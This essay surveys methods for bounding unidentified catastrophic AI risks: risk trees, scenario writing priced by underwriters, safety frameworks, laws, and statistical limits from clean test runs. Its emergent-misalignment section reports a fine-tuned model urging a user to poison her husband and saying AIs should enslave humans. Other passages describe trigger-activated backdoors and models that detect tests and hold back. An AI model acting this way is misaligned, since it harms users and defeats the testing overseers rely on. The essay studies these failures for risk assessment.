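# Bounding Unknown Unknowns in Catastrophic AI Risk Assessment

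## What would it mean to bound a risk nobody has identified?

Catastrophic AI risk assessment means working out how artificial intelligence systems could contribute to very large harm, and how likely that is. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) loosely defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the political and social order. Some laws now require such assessments. California's Senate Bill 53, as summarised in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), covers risks that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Assessors usually list the ways things could go wrong, estimate the chance and the damage of each, and combine the results.

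An unknown unknown is a way of failing that the people assessing the risk have not thought of, so their analysis leaves it out. To bound a risk is to state a ceiling on its probability or size, together with the assumptions under which the ceiling holds. Bounding unknown unknowns would mean stating a ceiling on the total risk, including the risk from failures nobody has described.

### Four kinds of not knowing

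Sometimes people know the odds. Suppose a developer runs a content filter on a million labelled messages and finds that it misses one harmful message in 200. The developer can then predict how often the filter will miss harmful messages from the same source over a month, though not whether it will catch the next one.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight called cases like this "risk" and used "uncertainty" for cases in which people can name an event but have no sound way to calculate its odds. A criminal group using a language model to help shut down a power grid is an example of uncertainty. The catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to anticipate have not happened, as Jackson and colleagues point out, so there is no record from which to calculate a frequency.

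Deep uncertainty goes further, because the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the model of the system, the probabilities of its inputs or the value of its outcomes. This definition is close to the wording of *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from RAND, the American research institute where much of the work on the subject began. The possible loss of human control over advanced AI is an example. Some researchers expect a highly capable system to accumulate resources and eventually push human concerns aside, while others doubt that training produces goals of that kind. The two groups would disagree about the causal model before they reached the probabilities. They might also disagree about how much benefit would justify a small chance of disaster.

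There are also events nobody has thought of. Nobody can give a current example, because naming an event requires having thought of it, so examples come only from hindsight. The best documented one in AI is emergent misalignment, which researchers discovered by accident shortly before they published it in February 2025, and which is discussed more fully below.

Deep uncertainty is easy to confuse with unknown unknowns. When people disagree about loss of control, the risk is already in somebody's analysis. An unknown unknown is in nobody's analysis, or at least not in the one that will guide the decision. What counts as unknown depends on who is assessing the risk. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) describes a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake put in his mailbox. He would have seen no risk in reaching for his mail, while anyone who knew about the snake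 would have seen a large one.

### How engineers add up a risk

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is the engineering practice of breaking an accident into steps, giving each a probability and combining them. The landmark example is the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, a large analysis of American nuclear power plants. Analysts use two main diagrams. A fault tree works backwards from the disaster through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could produce it. An event tree works forwards from an initial event, branching at each safeguard according to whether it holds. Kaplan and Garrick summarized PRA as three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? The answers form a table that lists each scenario with its probability and damage.

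In a hypothetical example, a developer releases a model to the public and expects ten dangerous attempts to misuse it each year. Two safeguards could stop each attempt: the model's trained refusals, and the screening of orders by companies that sell hazardous materials. Each safeguard fails one time in a hundred, and if both fail, the attempt causes a catastrophe.

| Does the model refuse? | Does the supplier stop the order? | Result | Expected number a year |
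|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (0.99) | Not needed | No harm | 10 × 0.99 = 9.9 |
| No (0.01) | Yes (0.99) | No harm | 10 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.099 |
| No (0.01) | No (0.01) | Catastrophe | 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 |

The yearly chance of catastrophe is about one in a thousand (0.001). That figure can be wrong even though every row is present. People skilled enough to persuade the model to help may also be good at deceiving suppliers. If the supplier's screening fails half the time in those cases, the yearly chance is 0.05, fifty times higher. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume such steps are independent, and that this is rarely justified.

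That mistake, though, concerns a scenario the analysts have already written down. PRA also depends on few scenarios being missing from the table. Jackson and colleagues summarize it as assuming that engineers can broadly identify and specify failure modes in advance. This is at least a reasonable ambition for a reactor, because people designed the pumps and valves, and an analyst can go through the drawings and ask what happens if each part breaks.

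Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain that a large AI model's internal structure comes from fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data, so developers lack a complete blueprint of its logic. The same model may write software for one customer and give medical advice to another. An analyst therefore can't work through a list of its parts or a short list of its uses.

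The formal models of standard decision theory also start from a grid in which somebody has already written down the available actions, the possible states of the world and the consequence of each action in each state, as Helgeson (2018) observes in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*. Theorists have relaxed much of the standard theory, for example by replacing single probabilities with sets of them. Most of these approaches still need the grid, though Helgeson notes a few proposals for agents who are aware that theirs is incomplete.

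### Why the sum is only a floor

Call the part of the total risk that comes from scenarios in the assessment the listed risk, and the part that comes from pathways missing from it the unlisted risk. Then

total risk = listed risk + unlisted risk.

If the assessment has N scenarios that do not overlap, with yearly probabilities p₁ to p_N, and U stands for everything left out, the yearly probability of catastrophe is p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N + U. Probabilities cannot be negative, so U is zero or more, and the sum over the named scenarios can never exceed the total. It is a lower bound. (This holds for the true probabilities. Analysts who greatly exaggerate the scenarios they have listed can end up with a sum above the true total, but that is one error covering for another.)

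Jackson and colleagues convened 22 experts from AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, who concluded that any modelling effort has to choose a narrow subset of scenarios. If that subset covers only a fraction of the possibilities, the result may systematically understate the total risk, so many current methods may amount to lower-bound estimates. There is also no objective test of when a set of scenarios is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has well-developed catalogues of attack techniques, and loss of control lacks historical precedents to start from. These conclusions are the judgement of a workshop, and nobody there measured how large the understatement is. Its direction follows from arithmetic, though, because leaving scenarios out of a sum of risks can only lower the total.

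How much this matters depends on how the number is used. A lower bound can still help someone find the most dangerous of the listed pathways or choose between two safeguards. It is a poor basis for a risk threshold (a level of risk that a developer promises or is obliged not to exceed) and for safety assurance (the case that a system is safe enough to use), because both are claims about the total risk. A sound list can show that a system is too dangerous, but it can never show by itself that the system is safe enough. Suppose the invented developer tolerates a 0.01 chance of catastrophe a year. If its event tree gives 0.02, the developer knows enough to stop. If the tree gives 0.001, the developer can claim that the total is below 0.01 only by also claiming that the unlisted risk is below 0.009, which is nine times the listed risk, and the tree provides no evidence about that.

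The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classifies this problem as completeness uncertainty. Its guidance on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) treats it as something staff must resolve when they compare results with the limits they accept.

Red teaming (a deliberate search for ways to make a system fail or cause harm) and dark speculation (some analysts' term for the organised imagining of catastrophes) both add to the list of identified risks. This raises the lower bound on total risk but does not provide an upper bound.

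Defenders of PRA answered this objection early. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study worried, in Kaplan and Garrick's paraphrase, about scenarios the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the method had this defect but rejected the conclusion that America should not build reactors. Any alternative would also need a risk analysis with the same defect, they argued, so the defect was no reason to prefer one option over another. This argument works only if the unidentified risk is about the same for every option, and often it is not. If people have run one technology for decades and have just invented the other, they have had far longer to discover how the old one fails.

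### A failure found by accident

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, wanted to know how well language models can describe themselves and were not looking for a new danger. They took GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a small, specialised dataset of 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with a programming task and the assistant replied with code containing a security flaw it didn't mention.

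The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. When the researchers asked it to rate the security of its code out of 100, it answered 15. When they asked it to rate its own alignment, roughly how well its aims fit human values, it answered 40, which led them to investigate. The model refused to give them a napalm recipe but gave harmful answers to harmless questions. It suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze, and it answered a request for philosophical thoughts by saying that AIs should enslave humans. The training data contained none of this. The researchers named the effect emergent misalignment.

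The fine-tuned model gave such answers 20% of the time on a set of eight questions and 5.9% of the time on a set of 48, while GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. The lower figure is the fairer estimate because, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) explain in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, the researchers fixed the 48 questions in advance but picked the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting.

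The controls make it hard to attribute the misalignment to fine-tuning in general. In a talk on *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans said that training the model on secure code produced no misalignment, and that training it on the same sort of insecure code produced almost none when the prompts openly asked for insecure code and gave a reason. A third comparison model, trained to accept harmful requests, behaved quite differently from the model trained on undisclosed flaws, which still refused most such requests.

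A careful risk list from before 2025 would probably have included the kinds of bad behaviour seen here. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett sorted the routes to AI catastrophe into deliberate misuse, accidents (including systems that pursue goals nobody intended), and structural pressures such as competition between companies. For their own tests, Schreiber and Goldstein drew eight categories of misbehaviour from earlier works on AI risk, among them deception, power seeking, violence and self-preservation. Researchers also already knew that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. But the lists lacked the path from a few thousand examples of sloppy code to a model that recommends murder. An analyst drawing an event tree for "customer fine-tunes the model on bad code" would most likely have ended it at "customer gets bad software". And the obvious check for damaged safety training, making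 a harmful request such as the one for napalm, gave a reassuring result.

The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that before publication the team surveyed AI safety researchers, who also found the results highly surprising.

Research on emergent misalignment moved quickly once it had a name. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI produced it by training models on bad advice about health, law and car maintenance. They also found that about 200 harmless training examples could remove it after training on insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large, and could usually avoid it by stopping training earlier. However, *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave the behaviour hidden until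 the right context appears, such as a prompt that looks like a code template. The problem may turn out to be manageable, but that is no reassurance about failures nobody has identified. Evans closed his talk by asking whether researchers could learn to predict such behaviour instead of discovering it by accident.

### Four things a bound can limit

People use the word "bound" for at least four different promises.

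Bounding an unidentified risk could mean setting a ceiling on probability, such as a claim that the chance of catastrophe from a given model is below 0.01 a year. A risk threshold requires this kind of bound, which has to cover every pathway, including those nobody has identified.

Capping the harm from a risk does not require estimating its probability. If an AI agent can spend only from an account that holds $500, its owner cannot lose more than $500 through that account, whether the cause is fraud, a programming error or something nobody has imagined. Emergent misalignment suggests why such caps are attractive. The harmful behaviour was familiar and only the route to it was new, and a limit on what a system can do applies whatever the route. But a limit on one channel leaves the others open, so an agent with a small budget can still send a damaging email.

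A tolerated error is how far an estimate can be off before the developer misses its limit. In the invented example, the best estimate of the share of attempts that get past the safeguards is 0.001 and the limit is 0.01, so the true share could be ten times the estimate without exceeding the limit. Info-gap analysis, a method from engineering, measures margins of this kind. The calculation doesn't show whether the actual error is within the margin.

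In the remaining sense, a bound is a guarantee about a policy. A developer might plan to release a model in stages and keep the ability to withdraw it, then check by simulation that this plan stays acceptable in each of ten thousand futures. Analysts call a plan robust if it stays acceptable across many futures, even if it is best in none of them. The guarantee covers only the simulated futures, which people build from mechanisms they have thought of.

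### Is the idea a contradiction?

An obvious objection is that we have to know what a risk is to bound it, and unknown unknowns are by definition risks nobody has identified.

A total can be limited without limiting each part separately. A household's electricity meter reading gives an upper limit on what a forgotten heater in the attic used last month. This limit assumes that all the current in the house passes through the meter. If a previous owner connected the heater to the supply ahead of the meter, the reading does not limit how much electricity the heater used.

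Kaplan and Garrick answered their critics in a similar way, by adding a row labelled "other" to the table for every scenario not listed elsewhere and asking what probability it deserved. They conceded that this might look like a logical trick, but noted that analysts always have some evidence about that row. Nothing in it has happened yet, or they would have given it a row of its own. They can then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to calculate how much this record should lower the row's probability. Statistical limits on failures not yet seen use the same idea, since a long run of trials without any failure is evidence against every frequent kind of failure, including kinds nobody has named.

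The assumption that future use will resemble the trials now plays the part that the wiring did, and for AI it is a substantial assumption. Thousands of harmless conversations with the original GPT-4o would have supported a low ceiling on malicious answers from that model, used in that way, but no ceiling for the same model after a customer had fine-tuned it on 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Betley's team also trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The Decoder reports that those models behaved normally without the trigger and badly with it. A tester who did not know the trigger could have kept recording harmless answers indefinitely, and any ceiling she calculated from them would have held only for conversations without the trigger.

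## How do developers and regulators look for unlisted AI risks?

Developers and regulators can look for unlisted risks by going through a system's properties one by one, writing stories about catastrophes, running open-ended experiments on a model, or watching for problems after release. When someone discovers a new way for an AI system to fail, part of the unlisted risk becomes listed risk, but the total risk stays the same until someone acts on the discovery.

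### Going through a system's properties

Reactor analysts work from a parts list, which AI systems lack. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a framework, PRA for AI, that instead uses an index of "aspects" of the system. These include its capabilities (what it can do), its domain knowledge (the subjects its knowledge covers) and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as logging in to a company's network).

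Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to maintain its software. The assessors collect what they know about the agent, including its specifications, its behaviour in tests and expert opinions. They then go through the index and look for hazards connected with each aspect. This agent can write code, and it has knowledge of how industrial control systems work and access to the live network.

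Next, they trace causal pathways in both directions. Working forwards, they ask what an aspect could lead to. For example, access to the live network could allow a faulty update that shuts down a substation and leaves a hospital without power. Working backwards, they start from a harm, such as a week-long regional blackout, and ask which aspects could contribute to it. This may reveal a combination they had missed, because abilities that are harmless separately can be dangerous together.

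The assessors then place each pathway in one band for likelihood and another for severity. A band can be an order of magnitude wide, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 a year, because there is too little history to support an exact figure. They record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice and reconcile their estimates with the results of other methods, such as benchmarks and red teaming. A workbook combines everything into a report card.

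An index helps assessors notice some gaps, because an entry such as "knowledge of control systems" stays blank until they write something beside it. A brainstorming session has no such entries to check. But people also wrote the index, so it can omit hazards too, and Wisakanto and colleagues describe the search as sampling the possible hazards. For unknown unknowns, they recommend repeating the assessment and leaving an ample buffer in the estimate.

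Even the backward search would probably have missed emergent misalignment, because an assessor would still have had to guess that insecure code could cause it.

Companies tend to start from a short list of harms and build scenarios for each. According to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment of leading AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, Meta holds workshops where experts look for new catastrophic outcomes and for ways a model could contribute to them. Meta then designs tests for any they find. These workshops can lengthen the list, but Meta considers a risk only if, among other conditions, someone can identify a causal pathway to the catastrophe and describe a scenario along it that testers can simulate. OpenAI has a similar condition for the risks it tracks most closely. This condition stops companies from spending their testing budgets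 on vague fears, but it also excludes any danger whose mechanism nobody yet understands.

### Writing catastrophes and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into observed ones, which have happened; imagined ones, which someone has described but which have not happened; and unimagined ones, which nobody has thought of. It proposes a process for turning unimagined catastrophes into imagined ones. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. An agency adds these estimates to a running total, publishes the story and the figures, and orders another story.

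American insurers already do part of this under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, which requires them to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. The government's 2024 scenario was a car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium. It specified the street corner, time of day, bomb size, wind direction and neighbourhoods under the plume. Insurers had to report what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and workers' medical care. They could estimate this because the scenario was detailed enough for them to look up which buildings and employees they covered in those neighbourhoods.

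Carpenter and colleagues sketch an AI version in which a terrorist uses a model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. Several of the scenario's five steps suggest a countermeasure. For example, a system that monitors requests to AI models could alert the security agencies, which could then check laboratories for the materials. These countermeasures are useful even if the underwriters get the probability badly wrong.

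The loss model comes from insurance mathematics. Let N be the number of catastrophes of one kind in t years, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the damage each one does. The total loss is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N.

If such catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ a year and do average damage of ξ, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. The full model also has a term for slow, continuous losses, which the procedure deliberately ignores. Across all three groups of events,

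total loss = observed loss + imagined loss + unimagined loss.

Underwriters can price only the first two, so the running estimate of the yearly loss is

(λ_O × ξ_O) + (λ_I × ξ_I),

where O stands for observed events and I for imagined ones. Carpenter and colleagues compare this with the estimate of an analyst who does no organised speculation and picks up only a fraction π of the imagined risk. Her figure is lower by (1 − π) × λ_I × ξ_I.

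In a hypothetical example, one kind of AI accident happens once every two years and costs $200 million each time, an average of $100 million a year. Scenario writers then add a catastrophe that underwriters expect once in 200 years at a cost of $40 billion, an average of $200 million a year. This raises the total estimate to $300 million a year. An analyst who counts only a quarter of the catastrophe's expected cost would estimate $150 million a year.

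This comparison takes the underwriters' figure as the standard, so it measures only how far the analyst's estimate is from the speculators', and both may be far from the truth. It leaves out losses that neither side imagined. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that people who have speculated a lot may also become overconfident and underestimate what remains.

The model depends heavily on the underwriters' ability to price events that have never happened. The terrorism exercise is a weak precedent because insurers in the Atlanta scenario were asked for losses, not for the chance of an attack. For observed events, the model estimates the rate by dividing the number of events by the number of years. That calculation gives zero for an imagined event, so the underwriters have to use judgement. If they estimate once in 200 years and the true rate is once in 2,000, the imagined loss in the example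 should be $20 million a year instead of $200 million. Experience would correct this error very slowly, because the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is about 95% at the higher rate and 99.5% at the lower one.

Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes in the damage estimates but assume that they average out to zero. In that case, the mistakes make the total less precise without pushing it up or down. But underwriters who all rely on the same wrong figure for how fast a disease spreads will err in the same direction, and adding more stories of the same kind will not correct the error.

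Another assumption is that once someone has imagined an event, it is never forgotten, and anyone who needs to estimate its risk has enough detail to do so. In real organisations, people leave and reports go unread. A scenario in an archive that the current assessors have never opened is an unknown unknown for them.

In the model, catastrophes also occur independently of one another. Carpenter and colleagues point out that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new method, and that a power grid failure can spread to the financial markets. A misaligned AI system might even choose a harmful action because people had not imagined it. The researchers therefore suggest keeping some stories secret, though this would make it harder for organisations to learn from one another.

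Separating the storytellers from the underwriters is probably the best part of the design, because a writer whose job is to imagine disasters has little reason to call one implausible. An independent underwriter can give a story about the end of the world a probability close to zero. If the underwriters' probabilities are right, the running estimate is still only a lower bound on the total risk.

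### What companies promise

Open-ended red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave without deciding in advance which harm to look for. It can reveal behaviour that nobody would have thought to list. Wisakanto and colleagues note that red teaming finds only failures that testers manage to demonstrate, doesn't cover possible threats systematically, and gets harder when a model can detect that it is being tested. Testers also have to choose which version of the model to examine, since some failures, such as emergent misalignment, appear only after further training.

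Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy that describes how the company identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On identifying unknown risks, every company scored between 0% (the framework does not mention the subject) and 10% (it barely acknowledges it). Amazon and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks". No company described a process for discovering new categories of risk. All 12 also scored 10% or less on feeding red-team findings into their risk models.

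The frameworks scored only slightly better on monitoring for new risks after release. Meta and Cohere scored 50% for having an internal process for this, and nine of the 12 scored 10% or less. Meta scored 75% for its plans to add new risks to its risk models. But that process starts only when a model could carry out an entire threat scenario, so it may miss dangers that develop gradually.

These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for it because they could not tell whether the practice had continued. A company might also promise a search and do it badly. The scores do show that an outsider could not hold any of the 12 companies to a serious search for unknown risks.

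The Future of Life Institute used the same categories for its July 2026 edition, which covers newer frameworks and some different companies. A panel of seven experts graded each company's framework as a whole, with no separate grade for unknown risks.

| Company | Provision for identifying unknown risks | Grade for the whole framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No specific measures before release to find new areas of risk. Relies on literature reviews, expert advice, internal research, monitoring and incident investigations | B- |
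| OpenAI | Red teaming, adversarial testing and rewards for people who report flaws, across its corporate, research and product systems | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | A commitment to keep assessing whether other areas pose severe risks | C |
| Meta | Exercises to work out whether models with new capabilities pose new risks | C- |
| xAI | No explicit process, though it stresses more realistic tests | D |
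| Alibaba Cloud, Z.ai | No published framework | D- |
| DeepSeek, Mistral | No published framework | F |

Anthropic has the best grade in the table, even though it has no specific search for new areas of risk before release. OpenAI's entry lists more activity, but it mostly describes a search for security holes, which may not reveal a new kind of harm from the model itself. More companies acknowledge the problem in writing than in the earlier ratings. No entry specifies how much a company will search or what result would delay a release.

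### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and developers can demonstrate compliance by signing its Code of Practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, taking into account the model's capabilities, its tendencies and what its surroundings allow it to do. Their evaluations should include open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties".

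The Code therefore requires signatories to look for risks beyond the named categories. For each risk they identify, signatories write scenarios, model them and set a limit of acceptable risk. A risk they miss gets no scenario, model or limit of its own. The Code also calls for safety margins to allow for uncertainty, but they apply only to the limits on identified risks.

California's SB 53 is narrower. Besides setting thresholds for casualties and damage, it requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material" and the harm to come from a single incident in which the model does one of several things listed in the law. New York and Illinois have similar definitions. An unknown unknown fits these definitions badly because it is hard to foresee and may not involve anything on the list. A court could still decide that a developer should have foreseen a risk it missed, but that argument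 would be hard to make about emergent misalignment, which surprised even AI safety researchers.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own. A developer that never promised to search for unknown risks doesn't violate its framework by failing to search, so companies have a reason to keep their commitments vague.

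Anthropic's policy of April 2026 adds a risk report, which the company publishes every three to six months whether or not it releases a model. The report must explain how Anthropic decided to continue developing and deploying its systems in light of the risks, and it must include threat modelling, which the policy defines as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". The policy sets capability thresholds in four areas: two levels of ability with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research and development. Regular publication lets the company add new findings often, but the requirement to describe specific threats means that the report covers listed risks.

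The US government has also started with named risk areas. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that its Super Intelligence Force, at its first meeting in October 2026, commissioned a study of AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, and ordered work on an incident-reporting system. Incident reports can reveal a failure that nobody had listed, provided it first happens on a survivable scale.

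### Does it help to admit that something may be missing?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers can test one by looking for defeaters, which are reasons the argument could fail. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help a beginner make a biological weapon, citing a test in which 50 beginners tried and failed. One possible defeater is that another beginner has succeeded with the model's help, which would make the claim false. Another is that the model detected the test and withheld help, which would make the evidence unreliable. A third is that real attackers may have more time than the volunteers did, so the claim might not follow even if the evidence is sound.

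Reviewers can use a checklist to ask questions like these about every claim in the argument, and they can investigate each answer. For example, they can rerun the test with a model that has less reason to suspect it is being tested, or give the volunteers another month. This is a good way to find weaknesses in an existing argument, but it helps less with dangers outside the argument's scope. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that wanting to build a manageable case can lead developers to define the system's use too narrowly and leave out some risks.

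The checklist could include one more defeater, that the system may fail in a way we have not considered. Nobody can refute this, and it applies to every safety case. If a reviewer treats it as fatal, no system can pass, but if she only notes it, it doesn't affect her decision.

The admission affects a decision only if it has a consequence. A regulator could require the listed risk to be no more than one-tenth of the tolerated total. The invented developer, with its limit of 0.01 a year, would then have to keep its listed risk at or below 0.001. An estimate of 0.002 would fail, though it would pass without the rule. The factor of ten would change the result, but nothing in the safety case supports that number.

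Unlisted risks can be a reason to prefer one way of releasing a model over another, even if the listed risks are equal. A developer that lets people download a model cannot take back the copies when someone discovers a new danger, while a developer that runs the model on its own computers can shut off access. How strongly this favors the second arrangement depends on the size of the unlisted risk.

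### When is a list long enough?

None of these search methods provides the objective test of sufficiency that Jackson and colleagues found missing. An assessor using PRA for AI can show that she has considered every heading in the index, but not that the headings cover every hazard.

Carpenter and colleagues come closest to a rule for stopping. They would continue for as long as

cost of the next story + cost of pricing it ≤ expected gain from the next round,

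where the gain includes better estimates of risk, new ideas for prevention and the value of keeping options open. The rule is sensible economics, but applying it means estimating the value of a catastrophe that nobody has yet imagined. They acknowledge that the answer depends heavily on expectations about exactly that. If one story about a car bomb teaches underwriters about car bombs in general, the gains should shrink and the work can stop. If people and AI systems keep creating new kinds of threat, it may be right to continue indefinitely.

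The number of scenarios a team imagines is also a poor guide to how many of the risks it has covered. A list of a hundred bombings in a hundred cities would be long but cover very little. Each scenario that is really new reduces the number of unimagined events by one, but nobody knows how many there were to begin with. If a team stops when new ideas become rare, it may have found most of the dangers, or its members may share a background and have run out of ideas. Bringing in people with different expertise would help determine which is true, though they will eventually run out of ideas too.

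## Can testing put an upper limit on failures not yet seen?

Open-ended red teaming is a search for failures that nobody has listed. The statistical methods in this section use the results of trials, often ones in which nothing went wrong, to estimate how common failures could still be, including those nobody has listed.

### What a clean run rules out

Suppose a system fails in a share p of its uses, and the outcome of one use has no effect on the next. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To get a 95% ceiling, a tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

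(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the failure rate when testing finds no failures. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the limit is 3 failures in 100,000 uses. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in twenty series of 100,000 tests would produce no failures.

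A ceiling of 3 failures in 100,000 uses still allows 30,000 failures over a billion uses. A developer who wanted at most a 1% chance of one or more failures in a billion uses would need a failure rate below 1 in 100 billion. To support that figure, the developer would need about 300 billion tests without a failure, or 300 for every planned use.

The same ratio is easier to meet when there are few uses. The invented developer from earlier expects ten dangerous attempts a year and tolerates a 0.01 chance of catastrophe, so each attempt can have at most a 0.001 chance of success. About 3,000 trials without a successful attack would support that limit. But each trial would have to be a complete attack, as skilled and persistent as a real one, which takes far more work than sending the model a prompt.

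### How much should a clean result change anyone's mind?

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a likelihood ratio to measure how strongly a clean result favours the model being acceptable over it being dangerous, which an upper limit on unseen failures doesn't measure. The ratio is the chance of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its chance if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio of 0.5 halves the odds that the model is dangerous.

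Take a dangerous model that gives harmful answers to 0.1% of test prompts and an acceptable one that does so half as often. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77.

An assessor who began at 50% would still put the chance that the model is dangerous at about 44%. If the harm rates were ten times higher, at 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result would lower her estimate to about 7%, because a clean test is stronger evidence of safety when the harm is more common.

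When two models' harm rates differ by a factor of two, it takes about 1.4/p clean trials to halve the odds that the model being tested is the more dangerous one, where p is the dangerous model's harm rate. If at most 100,000 independent trials can be run, they can't halve the odds when p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even if every trial is clean. A stricter standard of proof raises this minimum rate. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs the odds to fall by a factor of 100, which raises the minimum to about 9 in 100,000.

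Kaur compared eight published test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 items, against these requirements. On seven of the eight, a model that gave harmful answers 1% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of producing none during the test. At a rate of 0.1%, the model would have a 59% chance of producing none on AdvBench, and at 0.01%, an 81% chance on even the largest suite. None of the eight had an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that failed 1% of the time and one that failed half as often, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

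The audit used only the number of items in each suite and assumed the harm rates, so it checks the suites' size, not the quality of their questions. One of the suites, XSTest, measures how often models refuse harmless requests. Even so, public test suites are big enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones.

A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones can provide more evidence than a larger test. If an expert red team's campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. Kaur calculates that matching this reduction would take about 4,400 fixed prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable models and still 90% of dangerous ones, a failure would cut the odds by only a third.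 If it succeeded equally often against both, a failure would provide no evidence about whether the model is dangerous.

These success rates are illustrations and don't describe any real red team. To measure the first one, a laboratory has to run the campaign on a model it knows is dangerous. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the result. The rate for acceptable models is harder to measure, because somebody has to establish that they are acceptable. Trials are also easy to miscount, because an expert who sends a hundred messages, each adapted to the last reply, has carried out only one trial.

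### Starting from a partial belief

A likelihood ratio determines how much to change a belief but doesn't supply the starting belief. Software reliability engineers sometimes handle this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the part of her starting belief that she can defend, and the method fills in the rest in the way least favourable to the system.

For example, an assessor might be 90% confident, from the quality of a system's design, that it fails no more than once in 100,000 uses. She has no view about how the remaining 10% is spread. She wants to know how confident she can be, after n clean trials, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable belief puts the whole 90% at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the whole 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad system is most likely to pass. Bayes' theorem then gives

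confidence = 0.9 × (0.99999)ⁿ / [0.9 × (0.99999)ⁿ + 0.1 × (0.999)ⁿ].

After 3,000 clean trials, her confidence is at least 99.4%. It would be 95% if she had started at 50%, and only 68% if she had started at 10%. For a stricter target, a rate of at most 1 in 10,000, the same trials raise her confidence only from 90% to 92%.

With no starting confidence, the formula gives zero no matter how many trials succeed, so the method depends on evidence from outside the tests. For a conventional program, that evidence might come from a simple design and a documented development process. Developers of large AI models have less of this evidence because they lack a blueprint of the model's internal logic. A cautious assessor might also reserve some probability for flaws in her own analysis.

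### Counting what has happened only once

The rule of three applies when nothing has gone wrong. Often testers do see failures, of many kinds, and want to know how much they haven't seen. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a simple estimate. If n trials have produced f₁ kinds of outcome that appeared exactly once, then

chance that the next trial shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n.

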